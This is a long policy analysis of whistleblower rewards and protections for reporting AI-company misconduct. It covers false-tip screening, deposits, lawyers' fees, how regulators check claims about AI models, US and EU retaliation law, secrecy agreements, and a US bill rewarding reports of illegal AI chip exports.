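Withholding payment until the end doesn't stop people from sending tips that are unlikely to earn a reward. A plausible tip that takes ten minutes to write with an AI tool and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of earning $250,000 would be worth $25 on average. Bug bounties already have this problem. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or low-quality.

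Removing the reward may not help much either. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because of the volume of worthless AI-written reports. In early February he said that ending it "may not make much difference", according to the technology news site LWN. The number of reports later doubled again, but their quality improved, and about 15 to 16 per cent were real vulnerabilities, according to a summary of his post in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. By June, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* described a "tsunami" of good reports, more than one a day. Nearly all the later reports showed signs of AI assistance, so a regulator shouldn't reject a tip just because AI helped to write it. But although AI can find real flaws in public code, an outsider can't use it to learn what happened in a private meeting, so it may help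 liars more than honest whistleblowers when the subject is misconduct.

The SEC can bar people who file frivolous award applications, but it first warns them about each of the first three and gives them 30 days to withdraw it. This protects people who misunderstood the rules. But the process covers only award applications, so it wouldn't stop someone who sends thousands of tips and never claims an award. Stenberg also tried banning people who sent AI-written reports, but they could open a new account the next day. A regulator that verified identities could enforce a bar better, though it would need lawyers or another trusted intermediary to do this for anonymous whistleblowers. Someone who has sent many bad tips may still send a good one, so moving their tips to the back of the queue would be safer than refusing them.

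Another option is a refundable deposit. Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, argues that the organisation paying the bounty bears the whole burden of evaluating false reports, and that even a $100 deposit would probably make a huge difference. He would ideally return it to anyone who made an earnest mistake. According to *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, the Cantina platform returns deposits for valid reports and honest invalid ones, but keeps them if the report is spam or greatly exaggerates a flaw's severity. Code4rena has a harsher rule, described in *Bounties*, and keeps a deposit of about $25 for any invalid report.

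A $100 deposit per tip would have required $1.2 million from the two people who sent the SEC about 12,000 tips in a year. But it wouldn't deter someone who hoped to win $3 million with one elaborate lie, and it might deter a nervous employee, especially if a card payment could reveal who sent the tip. A regulator could require deposits only after a person's first few tips each year. It would also need someone independent to decide which reports were made in good faith because, as Cohen warns, a dishonest payer could keep the deposits.

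### Lawyers who share the award

Lawyers can screen tips before officials see them. They typically charge whistleblowers 30 to 40 per cent of the award plus costs, and get no fee if there is no award. If a case costs $50,000 to prepare and the fee is 35 per cent, a lawyer expecting a $1 million award should accept the case only if the chance of success is above 14 per cent. This removes many weak tips at no direct cost to the regulator. But for a $200,000 award, the chance must be above 71 per cent. Under California's SB 53, even an award of 30 per cent of the maximum fine would be only $300,000, so lawyers working for a percentage would turn away many true reports.

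Alexander Platt, a law professor, used freedom of information requests to study every successful whistleblower up to 2020 in two US programmes, one run by the SEC and the other by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Platt reports that each agency made twice as many awards to people with lawyers as to people without them. In total, those with lawyers received five times as much money from the SEC as those without, and 28 times as much from the CFTC. Clients of one firm received a fifth of the SEC's award money, and clients of another received two-thirds of the CFTC's. About a quarter of the SEC's award money went to clients of lawyers who used to work at the agency.

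Platt concludes that the agencies have handed the sorting of tips to well-connected lawyers whom nobody oversees. He estimates that lawyers and other intermediaries took as much as $300 million, enough for the SEC to roughly quadruple the staff who sort its tips. In his later journal article, also called *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, he notes that the SEC received an average of 49 tips every working day in 2021, so the tips do need sorting.

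The figures show that lawyers matter, but not how much they improve a tip's chances, because good lawyers choose strong cases and a dataset of successful whistleblowers leaves out every client whose tip failed. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* describes a more favourable study by Engstrom (2012), which examined more than 4,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act and found that specialist law firms helped to uncover larger frauds than less experienced firms did. But those lawyers have to file their cases in court, while lawyers in the SEC's programme deal privately with officials.

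Lawyers' fees also make the reward a weaker incentive. The engineer who needed an award of $6.7 million would need about $10.3 million if a lawyer took 35 per cent. An AI regulator could cap the percentage, publish which firms' clients receive awards, and employ or fund independent lawyers to help people with strong evidence but small expected awards. It should also accept tips from people without lawyers and check those tips in the same way, since few lawyers will know enough about AI to judge a disputed test.

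### Why honest mistakes should go unpunished

Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to the SEC can lose the award and face a permanent bar and prosecution for perjury. Larger rewards may need larger penalties for lying, as the model of rewards, penalties and proof showed. Extending those penalties to mistaken reports would deter many honest people from reporting, although officials would no longer have to prove what the reporter believed.

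In the earlier comparison, a true report of the hidden test had a 40 per cent chance of confirmation. The engineer would need an award of about $1.7 million to cover an expected loss of $668,400. A $500,000 penalty for every unconfirmed report would add $300,000 to the expected loss and raise the necessary award to $2.4 million. If the penalty applied only when officials concluded that someone had lied, and they wrongly concluded this in 1 per cent of cases where an honest report went unconfirmed, it would add only $3,000 to the expected loss.

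Liars would still face a large expected penalty. If 95 per cent of false accusations failed and officials proved the lie in 30 per cent of those cases, the expected penalty would be $142,500, more than twice the $63,000 that the false accusation was worth under the mixed payment with the higher floor.

Some reports are worth making even if they are probably wrong. An employee who sees a 30 per cent chance that managers are hiding a pathogen result should tell the regulator, because investigating poses far less risk to the public than waiting for certainty. If employees were penalised for mistakes, they would wait for more proof, and the regulator would lose the early warnings it most needs. Employment law similarly protects reports based on reasonable belief.

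The penalty should still cover people who deliberately exaggerate, such as an engineer who can prove a late filing but adds an invented story about a pathogen test. The regulator could deny the whole award in serious cases, but it should still investigate the late filing.

### Checking a claim about an AI model

To check the engineer's report, officials need to know what the company's model could do when it was tested and what managers knew. They should first order the company to preserve the exact version of the model, its safeguards, the test instructions, the model's answers, and staff messages about them. An order covering every test of that model for the past year would reveal less about the source than one that named a single deleted file.

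Legislators could make forgery harder by requiring companies to send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each safety test as soon as it is finished. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file is altered even slightly and can't be used to reconstruct it. Officials could then check whether a whistleblower's copy matched the original. A company could still fail to send the fingerprint of an embarrassing test, so a missing code wouldn't prove that a document was fake.

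Officials may then need to repeat the test, with more attempts if the two sides' claims are close. If the engineer says the model gives dangerous instructions in 20 per cent of attempts and the company says 1 per cent, 100 attempts are plenty. If the engineer says 2 per cent and the company says 1 per cent, officials would need roughly 1,600 attempts to keep the risk of wrongly siding with either one to about 5 per cent. They also need to agree on what counts as a dangerous answer before they see the results.

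The EU's new rules give officials strong powers to run such tests on general-purpose models. They took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers that run it, and can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of officials' activity, which might otherwise let the company see their questions and guess what the whistleblower had told them. But testing today's model won't show what managers knew when they approved last year's safety document, so officials also need the preserved records.

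Judging these reports requires staff who understand AI. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving AI disclosures have technical experts or ready access to them. The EU allows its officials to appoint outside experts, but the officials have to consider whether an expert shares owners or managers with an AI company, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The company concerned can object to an expert who isn't independent. These rules reduce the risk that a rival's consultant will judge the case, but they also shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

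The evidence may include trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon, so officials shouldn't circulate it among agencies by email. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommend a secure government office or hotline for AI disclosures, with set procedures for sharing and acting on them. They argue that this would protect companies' secrets and give whistleblowers more confidence that someone will use their information. For the most sensitive tests, experts could work on isolated computers at the company's site so that the model's weights stay there.

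### Protecting the accused company

An accusation can damage a company long before anyone knows whether it is true. Customers may leave, and the accusation may delay a new model, which could benefit a competitor. The regulator should therefore keep the company's name confidential until it makes a finding, unless the public is in urgent danger. It could still publish figures on how many reports it receives, how they are resolved and how long they take, as Ganz and Koch recommend.

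Limiting the scope of an audit also reduces the damage from a false report. To check the engineer's report, officials need the records of biological tests on one model, not every email in the company. Under the EU rules, the access officials demand must suit the aims of the evaluation. An AI regulator could also require a separate written decision to widen an audit. If a narrow check costs the company $100,000 and doesn't delay its next model, a rival gains little by inventing a complaint. But guilty managers may have moved the evidence to another project, so officials must be able to widen the audit quickly if the records are inconsistent.

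Delaying a release costs much more. The European Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if the danger is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach. Suppose a six-week delay costs $30 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if the report is true. The delay is worthwhile only if the report has more than a 15 per cent chance of being true. In the base-rate example, an unchecked tip has a 5 per cent chance of being true, and a tip that has passed the first check has a 32 per cent chance. Officials should therefore complete at least one check before ordering a delay, but they needn't wait for a full investigation.

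Before the Commission imposes a fine, it gives the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The company receives the documents mentioned in those findings, with confidential parts removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts named by the company can usually see the rest of the file without redactions, but they can't pass it on to the company.

Access to the Commission's file helps an innocent company expose a forgery, but it could put a whistleblower at risk. People who voluntarily give the Commission their own documents or information agree that it may grant this access, and the company's lawyers might work out who wrote a tip from what it describes. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases if disclosure would do more harm than good. An AI reward scheme should go further by keeping the whistleblower's identity out of the file wherever possible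 and relying on records that officials obtained from the company. The company could then challenge the evidence without needing to know who made the report.

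## Protection against retaliation and the limits of secrecy agreements

Leaving a whistleblower's name out of the case file may not hide their identity for long. If only four people knew about a hidden safety test, managers can guess which of them talked. The whistleblower then depends on the law against retaliation, which is harm an employer does to a worker for making a report, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of equity.

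### How a retaliation claim works

Suppose the engineer reports the hidden test to a regulator, and seven weeks later the company dismisses the engineer for poor performance. To win a claim, the engineer must show that the law protects the report, that the company took harmful action against the engineer, and that the report contributed to that action. The company can argue that it would have dismissed the engineer even without the report. If that defence fails, the engineer is entitled to a remedy.

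Legal protection depends on who made the report, what it was about and who received it. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or anyone in the company with the power to deal with the problem. It would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for such a report, even after the person has left.

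In a retaliation case, the hardest part to prove is usually that the report caused the harm. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to the objections and accused the executive of discriminating against a male employee, which the executive denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and much of the evidence in such a dispute belongs to the company.

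Legislators can make retaliation easier to prove by dividing the burden of proof. Ganz and Koch recommend a test in which the worker first has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision to punish them. The employer then has to show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have made the same decision without the report. The federal bill borrows this test from a law that protects aviation workers. In a 2024 case about the same test in securities law, the US Supreme Court ruled that the worker doesn't have to prove the employer meant to retaliate.

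The second step can decide the case. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the report contributed to the dismissal, and a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed the engineer anyway over missed deadlines. The engineer wins, because 60 per cent is enough for the first step but not for the second, where the company needs clear and convincing evidence. If the engineer had to prove that the company would otherwise have kept them on, the company would win.

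California goes further and presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report, though the employer can rebut this. The presumption would help the engineer dismissed after seven weeks, but it might also help a poor performer who expects to be dismissed and files a report to delay it. The employer can rebut the presumption fairly easily in that case if it has written records of the poor performance from before the report.

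Under the federal bill, a worker who wins a retaliation case gets the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. An engineer earning $557,000 a year who was out of work for two years would get about $2.2 million in double back pay. The worker has to complain to the Department of Labor first, but can take the case to a federal jury if the department hasn't decided within 180 days.

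That way out matters because the department can be very slow. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at the aircraft maker Boeing. The department's investigation took nearly four years, and another three passed before Barnett gave evidence. He died before finishing his testimony.

The bill gives a worker up to six years to go to court, but only after complaining to the department under the aviation rules, which allow 90 days. The bill seems to adopt that shorter deadline for the complaint. If so, an engineer who spent four months finding a lawyer could lose the claim.

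### Reasonable belief and motive

Most laws protect workers who reasonably believed what they reported, even if it turns out to be wrong. Ganz and Koch define a reasonable belief as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would have held in the same circumstances. The company therefore can't punish the engineer who didn't know that colleagues had strengthened the safeguards and repeated the test, but someone who invents a test result isn't protected.

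The standard depends on what the person was in a position to know. A court might find it reasonable for a data centre technician to take an alarming chat message at face value, but expect a biosecurity researcher to check which version of the model it referred to. When experts disagree about a danger, either side's belief can be reasonable. The test therefore works better for AI than a rule protecting only reports that prove correct, which would make the engineer's job depend on the outcome of a scientific dispute.

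Most laws also ignore why the person reported. Proof of a hidden test is just as useful to a regulator if it comes from an engineer angry about a missed promotion. Motives are usually mixed, and a trial about them would let the company focus on the engineer's character instead of the test. Ganz and Koch write that employers often use mixed motives to defeat otherwise valid claims, and they want statutes to explicitly rule out the argument.

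### Does seeking a reward weaken protection?

In the European Union and the United States, whistleblowers generally don't lose protection because they hope for a reward. The preamble to the EU's Whistleblower Directive states that a person's motives for reporting should be irrelevant. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act created both the SEC's rewards and a new ban on retaliation, and the SEC's rules protect people who report to it even if they don't qualify for an award.

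British law is stricter about payment, but only for some reports. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker who tells the employer or a designated regulator doesn't have to show that they weren't acting for gain. A worker who tells someone else, such as a newspaper, generally loses protection if they acted "for purposes of personal gain". The Act makes an exception for any reward payable under legislation, so an engineer could seek a statutory reward without failing this test, but not a fee from a newspaper. The exception probably wouldn't cover money from a private charity either, such as the payment some people online suggested for Kokotajlo.

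A British tribunal can also reduce compensation by up to 25 per cent if the worker reported in bad faith. The exception for statutory rewards applies to the personal gain rule and doesn't mention this reduction, so an employer might argue that a worker who reported mainly for money acted in bad faith and should receive less. On compensation of £400,000, the worker could lose up to £100,000. If Parliament creates a reward for AI tips, it could add a sentence to the law saying whether reporting mainly for the reward counts as bad faith.

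A bigger risk than motive is that a reward programme may encourage reports that the law doesn't protect. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who is fired the day after warning only a manager about a misleading statement to investors has no claim under that Act. Yet the SEC increases awards for people who report internally first. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect people who report internally, but mainly at publicly traded companies.

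If a legislature set up an AI reward office as an independent body and the protection law covered only reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", companies could argue that the office was neither. The law should explicitly protect reports to the office, and it should protect internal reports from the first day.

### American laws and bills compared

No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers, so they rely mainly on state law and on federal laws about particular subjects, such as securities fraud. The table compares three state laws with three federal proposals.

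| Law or proposal | People protected | Subjects protected | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of any law or regulation | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers' staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks | In force |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, and some individual contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
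| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Federal offences involving AI, failure to deal with substantial and specific dangers, and security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI | Not enacted |
| Defence-bill amendment | Nearly the same as the Act | Nearly the same as the Act | Inclusion in the final bill unconfirmed |
| Great American AI Act | Paid staff | Reports made with reasonable belief | Discussion draft |

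LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, because most of those companies are headquartered in California. The section would protect the engineer if hiding the test broke SB 53 or any other law, but not if the company had released a dangerous model without breaking any rule.

SB 53 partly fills that gap, but its definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, as Gantt explains on the labour law site OnLabor. The danger has to meet the threshold for casualties or damage and arise in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that contributed to psychotic episodes among its users would probably fall outside this definition, though it might well count as a danger to public health under the federal bill.

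It is also unclear which employees SB 53 covers. A biosecurity tester should qualify, but a software engineer who happened to see the tester's deleted results might not. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. This fits LawAI's account of an earlier draft, which covered contractors as well as employees. The threshold also fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in that draft to more than 50 in the final law, so the law protects fewer people but covers a somewhat wider range of dangers.

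New York's law covers every industry and does not require the danger to be catastrophic. But a worker must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as an imminent danger or a likely cover-up. Sayidali and colleagues write that New York is the only state whose law protects private-sector reports about dangers that break no law, but LawAI describes a similar rule in Illinois.

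The federal bill would extend this kind of protection nationwide. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider this the bill's most important feature. They imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds weak safeguards, misdescribes the tests in public and releases the model. After a disaster, a prosecutor might conclude that the company had committed a crime, but an employee deciding whether to report beforehand couldn't be sure of that. The employee wouldn't need to be sure to qualify for protection under the bill.

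*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) finds that the bill already meets most of the requirements for strong AI whistleblower legislation. One gap is that it protects reports of federal offences but not state ones. If the hidden test broke only California's SB 53, the engineer would have to show that they reasonably believed the company was mishandling a substantial and specific danger, or rely on state law.

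The bill also defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so an unpaid tester would have no protection. Someone at an outside testing firm would have protection against that firm, but apparently not against an AI company that cancelled the firm's contract in response to a report.

The bill also wouldn't protect disclosures to the media or campaign groups, as Bullock and Arnold point out, so it wouldn't have covered the open letter that Kokotajlo and others published in 2024. Ganz and Koch don't recommend protecting public disclosures in the United States, because that would be unprecedented there. Excluding public disclosures protects trade secrets and weapons information, but it leaves an insider with few options if both the company and the government ignore a warning.

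### Where the federal proposals stand

Senator Chuck Grassley's bill has supporters in both parties but has made little progress. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee in favour of it. The committee has to consider the bill first, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed it as being there in June 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses.

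Grassley and Senator Chris Coons therefore offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covers contractors, though Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on it by covering them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the text of the defence bill dated 8 December, has nine divisions. None is devoted to AI or whistleblowers, so the amendment, if it was included, would have to be a section within one of them. AI workers shouldn't rely on its protections until someone confirms that it is there.

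The third proposal is part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June that also includes transparency rules and independent checks on AI companies. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. Depending on the final wording, that could suspend SB 53's whistleblower rules. General employment laws such as section 1102.5 would be more likely to survive, since they aren't about AI.

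### Reporting AI Act breaches in the European Union

The AI Act extended the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, starting on 2 August 2026. Before then, according to Cleary Gottlieb, the Directive covered a report about AI only if it also concerned a subject such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. The Act's duties take effect at different times, so workers will be able to report more kinds of breaches as more duties begin to apply.

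The Directive is more generous to workers than the American laws in several ways. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, without the worker having to show that the report contributed to the harm. The employer then has to prove that it had other good reasons for its actions. The Directive also covers volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower. It protects public disclosures in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act in time.

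Workers can report to a national authority or directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, but it doesn't pay for tips. People can stay anonymous while they report and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. If the company later works out who they are, the Directive still protects them. The AI Office is probably the better recipient for a report about a hidden test of a large language model, because a national authority would have less power over such a model and might have less technical skill.

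The Directive is of limited use against American companies because national courts enforce it. An engineer at a company's Dublin or Paris office could bring a claim there. An engineer in San Francisco could send the same evidence to the AI Office, but would probably have to rely on American law if the company dismissed them for it. California's section 1102.5 might not help, because it concerns breaches of American federal, state and local law.

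The Directive doesn't protect people who knowingly report false information, and it requires member states to penalise them and provide for compensation to anyone they harm. The details vary by country. Germany can fine someone up to €20,000 for knowingly making false information public, and anyone who reports something false deliberately or through gross negligence must pay for the damage.

These penalties suit a system without rewards. In the earlier comparison of payment formulas, a false accusation was worth $250,000 on average under tiered payments, and a €20,000 fine would hardly discourage it. A European country that introduced large rewards would need to raise its penalties for lying.

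### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

Workers who have a right to report misconduct might not use it after signing a contract that appears to forbid reporting. Companies have good reasons for confidentiality agreements, since an engineer who takes training methods to a rival can do real damage. But the agreements are often so broad that they seem to cover reports to the authorities. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who believed that reporting through government channels would have breached their confidentiality agreements. This is only one person's account, but it is consistent with the Government Accountability Office's finding about broad secrecy agreements.

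In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC about the company's contracts. According to Wilson and colleagues, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had imposed onerous non-disparagement clauses, made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards, and required them to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The consent rule would have given the company advance notice of any report, and the waiver would have removed the incentive Congress created.

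The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids interfering with anyone's efforts to contact the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC also treats the contract itself as a breach of the rule, even if it never silenced anyone. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The rule therefore applies to private AI companies too, and to clauses that let people report but take away the reward.

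Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty. J.P. Morgan Securities paid that penalty over agreements with clients, not employees, so it is weak evidence of what an AI company would pay for an employment contract that violates the rule. It is not publicly known whether the SEC acted on the OpenAI complaint.

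The rule is also limited to securities law. The OpenAI whistleblowers argued that breaking public promises about safety had misled investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument would not apply to a company that had made no safety promises, however dangerous its models were.

OpenAI had already promised in May 2024 to drop its non-disparagement clauses. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed agreements with these clauses, though only five have publicly confirmed their release. OpenAI has also published a policy that recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, but AIWI warns that the policy's protections may not be legally binding. In an index that the Future of Life Institute published in January 2026, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating that its agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about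 safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored 0. Even a policy that scores well is weaker protection than a law, because the company can change it.

### What a law on secrecy agreements needs to do

The federal bill would make any contract clause unenforceable to the extent that it waived the bill's protections. This would help an engineer whom the company had sued, but Sayidali and colleagues argue that it would do little for one who fears a lawsuit and is still deciding whether to report. The company would lose nothing by keeping the clause in its contracts. They propose an AI version of Rule 21F-17, under which a regulator could penalise a company just for imposing such a clause. SB 53 already forbids contracts that stop covered staff from making protected reports, but it covers few staff.

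A company can sue over the disclosure of trade secrets even without a contract. Since 2016, however, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. An engineer who thinks a company is hiding a legally required test result can therefore send the result to a regulator in confidence. The immunity doesn't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

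The federal bill doesn't clearly close this gap. It protects only "lawful" acts, and a company could argue that disclosing a trade secret to report a danger that breaks no law isn't lawful. Wilson and colleagues argue that a finding of serious risk may not be a trade secret, even if the testing method is. But an engineer may need to show the method to prove the finding. It would be safer to extend the immunity to confidential reports about substantial dangers.

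LawAI warns against a law that protects every disclosure about advanced models, because a rival could then hire one employee and obtain a company's most valuable secrets. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help someone copy it. Limiting the immunity to confidential reports to officials and lawyers would remove most of both risks.

### Equity, visas, arbitration and job duties

Equity gives AI companies unusual power over their staff. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees often have to wait for a sale that the company organises. A company could retaliate by cancelling a whistleblower's vested shares or excluding that person from the next sale. The federal bill mentions neither form of retaliation. Ganz and Koch think existing case law makes it likely that workers can recover lost equity. Sayidali and colleagues are less confident and worry that a court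 could call the value of private shares speculative.

If a court left equity out of two years of double back pay, the engineer on $557,000 would get about $1.0 million to $1.3 million less. Sayidali and colleagues want the law to include a sentence making it illegal to take back equity as retaliation. The law should also cover exclusion from share sales. It should set a date for valuing lost shares, because an AI company's value can change enormously during a lawsuit.

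For workers on visas, time is the main problem. Someone on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under the federal bill, they might have to wait 180 days before they could go to court. Ganz and Koch recommend letting such workers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe the misconduct they reported took place. They also want courts to be able to order employers to keep or reinstate workers while their cases continue. This would help all workers, especially those whose right to stay depends on their job.

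Many employment contracts also require arbitration, so a private arbitrator decides disputes, usually in a closed hearing. The company avoids a jury and bad publicity, and other employees may never learn that someone made a similar complaint. The federal bill would let whistleblowers go to court despite such a clause. States would struggle to do the same, because federal arbitration law generally overrides state laws against these clauses. This is one of the strongest reasons for a federal law, even in California, which already protects whistleblowers fairly well.

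Companies can also argue that a safety tester who reported an alarming result was only doing their job, not blowing the whistle. Lawyers call such reports duty speech. This argument would remove protection from the people most likely to find dangers. California's section 1102.5 rules out the argument for reports of legal breaches, and SB 53 is aimed specifically at staff whose job is to handle risk. Ganz and Koch recommend expressly protecting duty speech. The federal bill doesn't do this, though it contains no exception for duty speech.

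### Why protection and payment do different work

Suppose a new law gave the engineer in the earlier example a 50 per cent chance of recovering two years' lost pay in court. The expected loss from reporting would fall from $668,400 to $334,200. With double back pay, it would fall to zero, although the engineer might wait years for the money and would still have a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing.

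But even perfect protection only leaves the engineer as well off as if they had stayed silent. Someone who doesn't care much about the danger, or who thinks the regulator will do nothing, gets no extra reason to report. Protection also can't cover every kind of harm. Old colleagues may stop calling, and a rival company may quietly decline to hire a known whistleblower. Under the federal bill, the rival wouldn't count as the engineer's employer, so it would be hard to hold responsible. A reward can compensate for losses like these without anyone having to prove who caused them.

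Rewards also fail to help some whistleblowers. An engineer who makes an honest mistake gets no reward, and neither does one whose accurate tip the regulator is too busy to pursue, but both still need their jobs. A retaliation claim can succeed in either case, because it depends on what the engineer reasonably believed, not on what the regulator later proved. By contrast, someone who has retired and has no shares left to lose has little use for protection but might report for a reward. So might a worker who has already had to leave the country, since the SEC's programme pays people who aren't US citizens.

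Protection is also much easier to introduce than rewards. Bullock and Arnold note that a law like the federal bill only requires companies not to retaliate. A reward programme needs a regulator that can check claims about AI, and money to pay whistleblowers whose claims prove true.

Better protection makes a reward programme cheaper, because insiders who risk less need smaller awards to come forward. Protection also helps people whose reports could never earn a reward.

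## A complete scheme in a bill: rewards for reporting illegal AI chip exports

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed unanimously in May 2026, covers the decisions that any reward programme requires: who can claim, how to screen out false reports, how to protect the people who report and where the money comes from. It would pay people who report illegal exports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce agency that enforces export controls. The bill applies to every kind of controlled export, but its sponsors are mainly worried about advanced AI chips reaching China.

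### Why chip smuggling suits a reward

Smugglers get round the American restrictions by buying chips through front companies and resellers in other countries. At least eight Chinese smuggling networks have reportedly made deals worth more than $100 million each, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. Warner sponsored the bill with Senator Mike Rounds.

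The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, describes an even larger case. The Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The violation came to light only when an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart and recognised TSMC's work, though people at the front companies presumably knew long before.

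Reports of illegal chip exports are easier to reward than reports of most AI misconduct. Sending a restricted chip to China without a licence is illegal, however dangerous anyone thinks the chip is. Invoices, serial numbers and shipping records can prove where the chip went, although the exporter may claim that the buyer deceived it. BIS can then impose a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction.

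The witnesses may also need smaller awards. Suppose a shipping clerk on $70,000 a year has the same 60 per cent chance of losing two years' pay as the engineer described earlier. The expected loss is $84,000. With a 30 per cent chance of an award, the figure used earlier for chip exports, the clerk would need an award of $280,000 to offset that loss. Ten per cent of a $2.8 million fine would be enough.

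### One tip from start to finish

Suppose two employees of an American server maker discover that $50 million of AI servers sold to a reseller in Malaysia are going to China. They have the invoices, the serial numbers and emails in which a sales manager names the true buyer. The text the Senate passed, available on Congress.wiki, sets out what would happen next.

The two employees can report together through a secure online portal, or anonymously by another route, including through a lawyer. Commerce officials may require their names before paying them. The employees can report before the servers leave, because the portal accepts reports about goods that are "about to be" exported and the law also punishes attempts. A tip that stops the shipment can still lead to a fine and an award.

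Officials have 60 days to decide whether the report is credible and, if it is, to open a formal investigation. They must pursue it urgently and finish within a "reasonable" time, with no fixed deadline. They must update the employees within 90 days of the report and at least every 90 days after that. The updates might contain little, because officials can leave out anything that could compromise an investigation, including whether one exists.

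If BIS imposed the maximum fine of $100 million and the company paid in full, the two employees would split equally an award of 10 to 30 per cent of the fine, the same range the SEC uses. Each would get $5 million to $15 million. If the company went bankrupt after paying $40 million, each would get $2 million to $6 million. Officials would choose the percentage according to how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was.

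The equal split could discourage people from reporting together. An employee with most of the evidence gives up half the award by bringing in a colleague, which makes financial sense only if the colleague at least doubles the expected award. If the employee alone had a 20 per cent chance of success, the pair would need at least a 40 per cent chance.

The scheme has two other weaknesses. Officials "may" pay an award but don't have to, so the employees can't be sure of even the 10 per cent minimum. The award is a share of the fine, so if agents seized the servers and BIS imposed no fine, the employees would apparently get nothing. That looks like a drafting mistake, because the bill elsewhere lists forfeiture among the results the programme should reward.

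### False reports

Officials can pay only for information submitted under penalty of perjury. But a person who doesn't want an award, such as someone at a rival chip distributor hoping to trigger an investigation, doesn't have to swear to anything.

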